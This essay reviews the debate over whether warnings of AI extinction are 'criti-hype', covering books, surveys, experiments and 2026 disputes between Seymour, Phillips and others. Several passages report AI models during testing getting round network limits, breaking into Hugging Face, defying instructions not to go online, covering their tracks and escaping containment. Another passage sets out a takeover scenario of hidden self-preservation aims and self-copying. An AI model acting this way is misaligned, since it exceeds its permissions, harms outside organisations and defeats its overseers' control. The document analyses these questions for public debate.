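*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, makes the charge at book length. Vinsel interviewed Bender, and Hanna directs research at Baker's institute. The two had been mocking inflated claims about AI on a podcast since 2022. Their book opens at a forum in late 2023 where Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy and the talk of p(doom) "a ruse". They say it makes the companies look almost godlike and distracts people from noticing what the companies' products are doing now.

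They also object to the term "AI", which they say is a marketing label for several unrelated kinds of automation. A program that recommends films has little in common with one that helps set bail or one that writes text. When companies sell all of these as "AI", a fluent chatbot makes the others seem intelligent too, and officials may trust a program that decides who gets welfare benefits because they were impressed by one that writes poems. This useful warning applies to alarmed critics as much as to salespeople.

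The spread of answers at Schumer's forum shows that the guests had no agreed way to estimate the risk. The risk could still be well above zero, because people who cannot measure a danger can underestimate it as easily as exaggerate it.

The book's examples of present harm are also more varied than its title suggests. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched her to someone stealing a car. Other software does harm because it works, such as the apps teenagers use to turn photographs of classmates into fake nudes. Bender and Hanna also describe a targeting system that let the Israeli military expand its list of targets in Gaza very quickly. A reader who concluded that AI is merely a con would be prepared for cases like Woodruff's but badly prepared for the other two.

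These critics agreed that talk of extinction served the companies, but they agreed on little else. LeCun was building AI and wanted people to use it. Weiss-Blatt approvingly quoted a Meta employee who said that the leading firms took safety very seriously. Bender and Hanna call the heads of such firms robber barons, and Hanna's institute wanted regulators to make the firms disclose more and to stop them from exploiting workers.

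Some opponents of the industry think attacking hype is the wrong approach. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer list the claim that doomerism is advertising among the arguments they find "dangerously inadequate". Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype matters because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry, whether or not the claims are accurate, so he recommends organised resistance over teaching people to spot false claims. If he is right, Vinsel's demand for a realistic picture of the technology is not enough, because a true account of a powerful system could help its owners as much as a false one. *What's the right way to talk about AI?* (2025), by mathbabe, raises a different doubt. mathbabe had once planned a book called "The AI Con", but thought The Atlantic made a strong case that critics like Bender and Hanna had become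 too dismissive.

### What the signatories wanted

Most of the people who signed the pause letter were not running AI companies. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, writing for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 of the earliest signatories to ask why they had signed. They got 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Many of the people they quote were professors, including Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan, though some worked in industry.

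Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. They signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power, much the same issues that critics accused the letter of neglecting.

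A professor worried about misinformation has nothing obvious to gain from OpenAI's sales, so these interviews count against the idea that the signatories were advertising. The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that it is biased. It leaned towards MIT, and the people who replied may have differed from the roughly three-quarters who did not.

The interviews also support the critics' argument. Newspapers reported that hundreds of experts had signed a letter about losing control of civilisation, and readers would naturally have assumed that those experts expected it to happen. If most did not, their names made the prediction look better supported than it was. This looks like an example of criticism lending credibility to hype, which on Vinsel's account requires no bad motive.

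The Center for AI Safety's statement was a single sentence about extinction, so nobody could have signed it for the sake of other content. Some signatories had reasons to keep quiet. Hinton, for example, had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

### Whether the warnings crowded out present harms

Baker's other complaint was that hypothetical dangers distract the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". The editors of Nature similarly wrote in June 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, cites the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Popular Science also quotes Hendrycks, who thought it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.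 Neither reply settles whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on individuals. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they showed some participants five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw news items about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how likely various outcomes were, how serious they would be, and whether AI could cause them. The studies included 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

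The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. One result in the second study pointed towards distraction, as people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without a correction three or four of them would be expected to pass by luck alone. In the third and largest study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

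This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not stop people from caring about biased software. It also supports one part of Vinsel's argument, since people who read the warnings came to see AI as more capable, at least of causing disaster. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether these readers were also more willing to buy AI products or invest in them.

A more serious limit of the experiments is that participants could give every danger a high score, whereas a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of days. Participants also answered after a single exposure to headlines, which is very different from months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the distraction claim as still contested. It takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens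 to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Government actions in the autumn of 2023 are mixed evidence on whether the extinction warnings drew attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic misuse. Two days later, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of its four round tables on risk concerned misuse, loss of control and unpredictable advances in the most powerful systems, and the fourth concerned the effects of AI on society. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle matters such as bias and misinformation. Finding out whether those bodies lost anything because of the summit would require comparing their budgets, staff and enforcement cases before and after it.

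## The dispute over AI danger in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The dispute over the extinction warnings now concerned these events as well as forecasts. In September the American socialist magazine Jacobin published two articles on consecutive days. One used Vinsel's term "criti-hype" against the people giving the warnings, and the other argued that the left should stop dismissing the warnings as criti-hype.

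### The resignation and the bill

In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported an intrusion into its internal datasets. OpenAI then admitted that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing on hacking tasks. Early in September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would also pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties. Bender and Hanna (2026) had already criticised a panel Sanders held on the subject, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*.

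On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused the AI companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon expected to be accused of criti-hype, or something like it. TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* quotes him insisting that "this is not a marketing stunt" and claiming that senior people in the industry sound calmer in the press than in private.

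Evan Hubinger then backed him while still working at Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger leads the company's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports a more surprising supporter, Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. He now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

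Commentators divided quickly. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argued that apocalyptic ideas help the industry attract investment. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. On the day of Coxon's post, Jacobin published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risk as real and as a reason to take on the industry's concentrated power.

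### Seymour on goals and sales

The British socialist writer Richard Seymour argued against the warnings in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin on 16 September. The website Africa Is a Country retitled the article *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026). Seymour begins with the theory behind the fear, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this theory, a machine can become very capable without acquiring good aims. Training might leave it with an unintended aim, such as avoiding being switched off, and it would then have a reason to hide that aim until it was strong enough to act. It might copy itself to other systems, or take over a laboratory that could make biological weapons.

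Seymour replies that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed function that runs again each time somebody uses it, with no inner life and nothing that actively persists between uses. Researchers may say that it wants something because this helps them predict what it will do. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, and chess players adopt it when they say that a program wants to protect its queen. Seymour accepts this shorthand, but he says criti-hype exploits the mistake of treating it as a cause, as if a "goal" that is only a pattern in the model's output could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

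Seymour is right that a model's habit of finishing tasks does not by itself imply that it will fight to survive. But a thermostat has no desires either, and it still keeps the boiler running when somebody opens a window. The safety question is whether a system keeps finding ways to reach a result when something blocks it, and Seymour's own account of the Hugging Face break-in describes models doing this. They inferred that a server there held the answers to their tasks, got round the limits on their network access and broke in.

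The models also had some of the persistence that Seymour thinks language models lack, because OpenAI ran them inside a harness, software that lets a model act as an agent over many steps. Seymour cites the harness to argue that a language model alone cannot hack anything. That is true, but the models did break into Hugging Face when run with the harness. His argument works better against the later steps of Bostrom's story, because nothing in the break-in shows that a model had a lasting secret aim.

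He is more generous about motives than his title in Jacobin suggests. He does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He also explains that someone could believe it and keep building the technology on the grounds that if conscientious people stop, reckless people will build it without constraints. The danger then becomes the company's reason to exist. Jacobin's caption to the article adds the commercial argument that a machine powerful enough to destroy everybody is also worth a massive share of society's resources. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026), another reprint, introduces the argument as one about misdirecting both opposition and regulation.

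Seymour says the apocalyptic claims have not hurt the companies' valuations, and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. But as in 2023, investors may simply have been impressed by the product.

### Phillips on wolves

Leigh Phillips, a left-wing science writer, published the opposing article the next day. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, quotes blunter remarks Seymour had made on X, where he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game." Phillips concedes that the suspicion is reasonable, because Silicon Valley had recently sold the public cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, and people had lived through a long series of false alarms about the apocalypse, from overpopulation to a particle collider creating a black hole. But he points out that the lesson of the boy who cried wolf is that false alarms leave people unprepared for a real wolf, not that there are no wolves.

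A record of false alarms is a reason to give someone's warnings less weight, but it isn't evidence that there is no danger. If someone warns of disaster constantly, other people learn nothing from the warnings and have to check for the danger themselves. This is Phillips's main point. He writes that the plausibility of criti-hype, deliberate or unwitting, "should not substitute for examining evidence". One of his examples of a false apocalypse, the Y2K bug, is a poor one, because programmers spent years before 2000 correcting dates in old software, which Vinsel and Russell would call maintenance.

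Phillips also disputes the idea that the warnings come mainly from people with something to sell. He cites independent academics, whistleblowers and officials, including Britain's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to banks' systems. Bailey's warning is not about extinction, but Phillips argues that a reader can find extinction implausible and still conclude that the dangers are far greater than the sceptics admit.

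Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes a similar argument using a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences. Most were academics without company ties, and over half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more. This result is hard to explain as a sales campaign, but it is weaker evidence that the danger is real, since researchers with different employers can make the same mistake. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI.

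The academic literature gives Seymour some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little justification. Some papers assumed that machines would become conscious, or defined AI as a rival to humans. Using Brock's phrase, they write that regulators need to know whether these risks are "wishful worries" or plausible futures. But they searched for papers in September 2024, nearly two years before the break-ins, and excluded work without peer review, which includes much of what AI companies publish about their own models.

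### What 2026 added

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that promises of human-level AI persist partly because they are too far in the future to check. Extinction forecasts are also hard to check. If Hubinger is right that the chance is a little over 10%, humanity will probably still be here in 2036, so its survival would not prove him wrong. Some of the claims behind the forecast are easier to check, such as whether models can get into real systems, whether they stay within their instructions and whether they are speeding up AI research.

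Seymour and Phillips describe the Hugging Face break-in very differently. Seymour quotes Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, as saying that OpenAI had built the system to hack servers and get round restrictions. On this view nothing "went rogue" and OpenAI was merely sloppy. Phillips says that the agents defied explicit directions not to go online and tried to cover their tracks. Both can be partly right, because a system built to hack can, in pursuing its task, break in somewhere nobody wanted it to.

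Phillips reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had also escaped containment and reached outside networks during testing. That makes it harder to blame the whole problem on one sloppy firm, though all three may have been careless in similar ways.

The word "criti-hype" combines three claims, and this evidence bears on the claim that the warnings overstate the technology. In 2020, it would have been speculation to write that AI agents might break into companies without their developers intending it, but by September 2026 such break-ins had been reported. However, they involved recklessness in carrying out assigned tasks, which is very different from a plan against humanity.

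Whether talk of danger helps sellers is a separate question. Seymour suspects that it did in this case, and writes that OpenAI cannot have been unhappy with the coverage. He may be right about some investors. But customers also learned from the coverage that OpenAI had lost control of its own test, which gives companies a reason not to trust its software with their files. Sales figures from the weeks after the disclosure would be better evidence than a guess about OpenAI's reaction.

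The remaining claim is that people gain by warning about AI danger. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, which suggests he was not trying to promote the company. But the attention he received was a kind of reward, and Hubinger gave a similar warning without giving up anything so obvious. Two cases are too few to show what critics in general stand to gain.

Coxon's warning also depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. Jones (2026) wrote in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* on 28 October that there was no evidence of such self-improvement.

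Whether Jones is right depends on what counts as AI improving AI. If AI tools help developers finish the next model sooner, AI is already helping to build better AI, even if people still direct every step. That is much less than the runaway explosion Seymour describes, and someone looking only for an explosion would miss it. Jones does not say which of the two he was looking for.

None of this establishes a risk of extinction, let alone a 10% risk. Phillips quotes Nathan Robinson, who runs the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, asking how AI would kill literally everyone. The break-ins make some early steps in that scenario more believable, but the later ones, such as a lasting hostile aim and the means to defeat every human response, remain as uncertain as before.

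### Companies that warn about their own products

Vinsel's original targets were mostly outsiders, such as professors and film-makers who turned companies' boasts into warnings. Doctorow extended the term to a boastful AI scientist in 2021, and by 2026 this broader use was common. Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition and applies it to an industry that says its own product could wipe out humanity. Jones, whose article first appeared on the website of the campaign group Pull The Plug, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

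Jones's definition changes how criti-hype is supposed to work. Vinsel's outside critic made the boast more credible by having nothing to sell. An employee does have something to sell, so the employee's warning has to gain credibility from inside knowledge or from the impression that the speaker is admitting something against their own interest. Jones's definition also requires intent, because somebody who uses self-criticism "to promote" a product is doing it deliberately, whereas Vinsel's critic can be sincere and still spread hype. Seymour's concession that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say therefore fits Vinsel's sense of the word but clashes with Jones's.

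Newport has a separate term, "doom trolling", for what AI companies do. *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison is a good complaint about responsibility, but it also exposes a gap in the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch, since nobody buys a truck because it may catch fire. Danger can sell AI only if buyers believe that the frightening ability is the one they are paying for. Serazio (2026) takes roughly this view in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that the warnings double as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power. This is more plausible for an investor hoping for the next industrial revolution than for a hospital choosing appointment software.

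Anthropic went public on 19 November, and In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* reports that the banks behind the offering were collecting $550 million in fees. Jones had complained in October that he could no longer tell whether a new "catastrophe" was real or a share sale was coming. The money at stake is a fair reason to look harder at what insiders say. But the order of events cannot show that Coxon's resignation raised the share price, and the resignation might as easily have alarmed some of the buyers.

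Alexander calls the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false", partly because the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee much the same, according to openparliament.ca, and said that the concerns go back decades. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore did not invent the fear to sell chatbots, though they may still benefit from it now. Krueger was more careful than Alexander here, and allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

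Jones and Phillips disagree less than their articles suggest. Both use the fable of the wolf, and both want claims that the public can check. Jones calls the existential threat "very real", though not apocalyptic, and lists rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure among the serious risks. He objects to round numbers given without evidence and to journalists who repeat them. Both men's advice implies that a journalist should ask Hubinger how he reached 10%.

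### Power and use

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix, a cognitive scientist, and Ingeborg Glimmer object to criticising AI mainly as hype. They think both sides spend too long on whether claims about AI are accurate, and argue that the project behind a claim can succeed even if the claim is false. They name Bender and Hanna, whose work they partly accept, but do not mention Vinsel.

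One of their examples is the US State Department's use of AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. Even when the software flags the wrong student, it frightens other students into silence, and unpredictable mistakes may frighten them more. Their other main example is pay. An employer who can threaten to replace paralegals with software can hold down their wages even if the software does worse work, just as cheap furniture sells well even though much of it won't survive a second house move. The claim that AI will replace these workers is therefore both an advertisement to investors and a threat to the workers.

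This is a gap in the criti-hype argument, which is better at catching exaggeration than at explaining what powerful people do with mediocre tools. But accuracy can also give people power. A union negotiator who can show that the software misses half the relevant documents is in a stronger position than one who can only say that management is using it as a threat. Overstatement also does damage. In *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), a Jacobin article on present harms, Branko Marcetic says that inflated claims have encouraged the use of AI in war and health care before it was ready. Blix and Glimmer themselves say that pushing back against false claims remains important.

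Green, writing with Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang, is more specific about how to resist. They want opponents to undermine the legitimacy of the people who spread hype and to build collective power behind other plans for the technology. Undermining that legitimacy is difficult without fact-checking, because people's false claims are among the best reasons to distrust them.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* combines concerns about power and danger. It asks why private companies should have so much control over the human future, whether or not AI will end it. Blix and Glimmer give less weight to the concern about danger. They call AI a weapon in the hands of the powerful and dismiss talk of models that scheme. Their account fits the visa software well, since officials chose its targets, but fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly, because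 OpenAI had not chosen Hugging Face as a target. Phillips wants organised labour and state regulation to confront AI's dangers together, which would require rules for both kinds of case.
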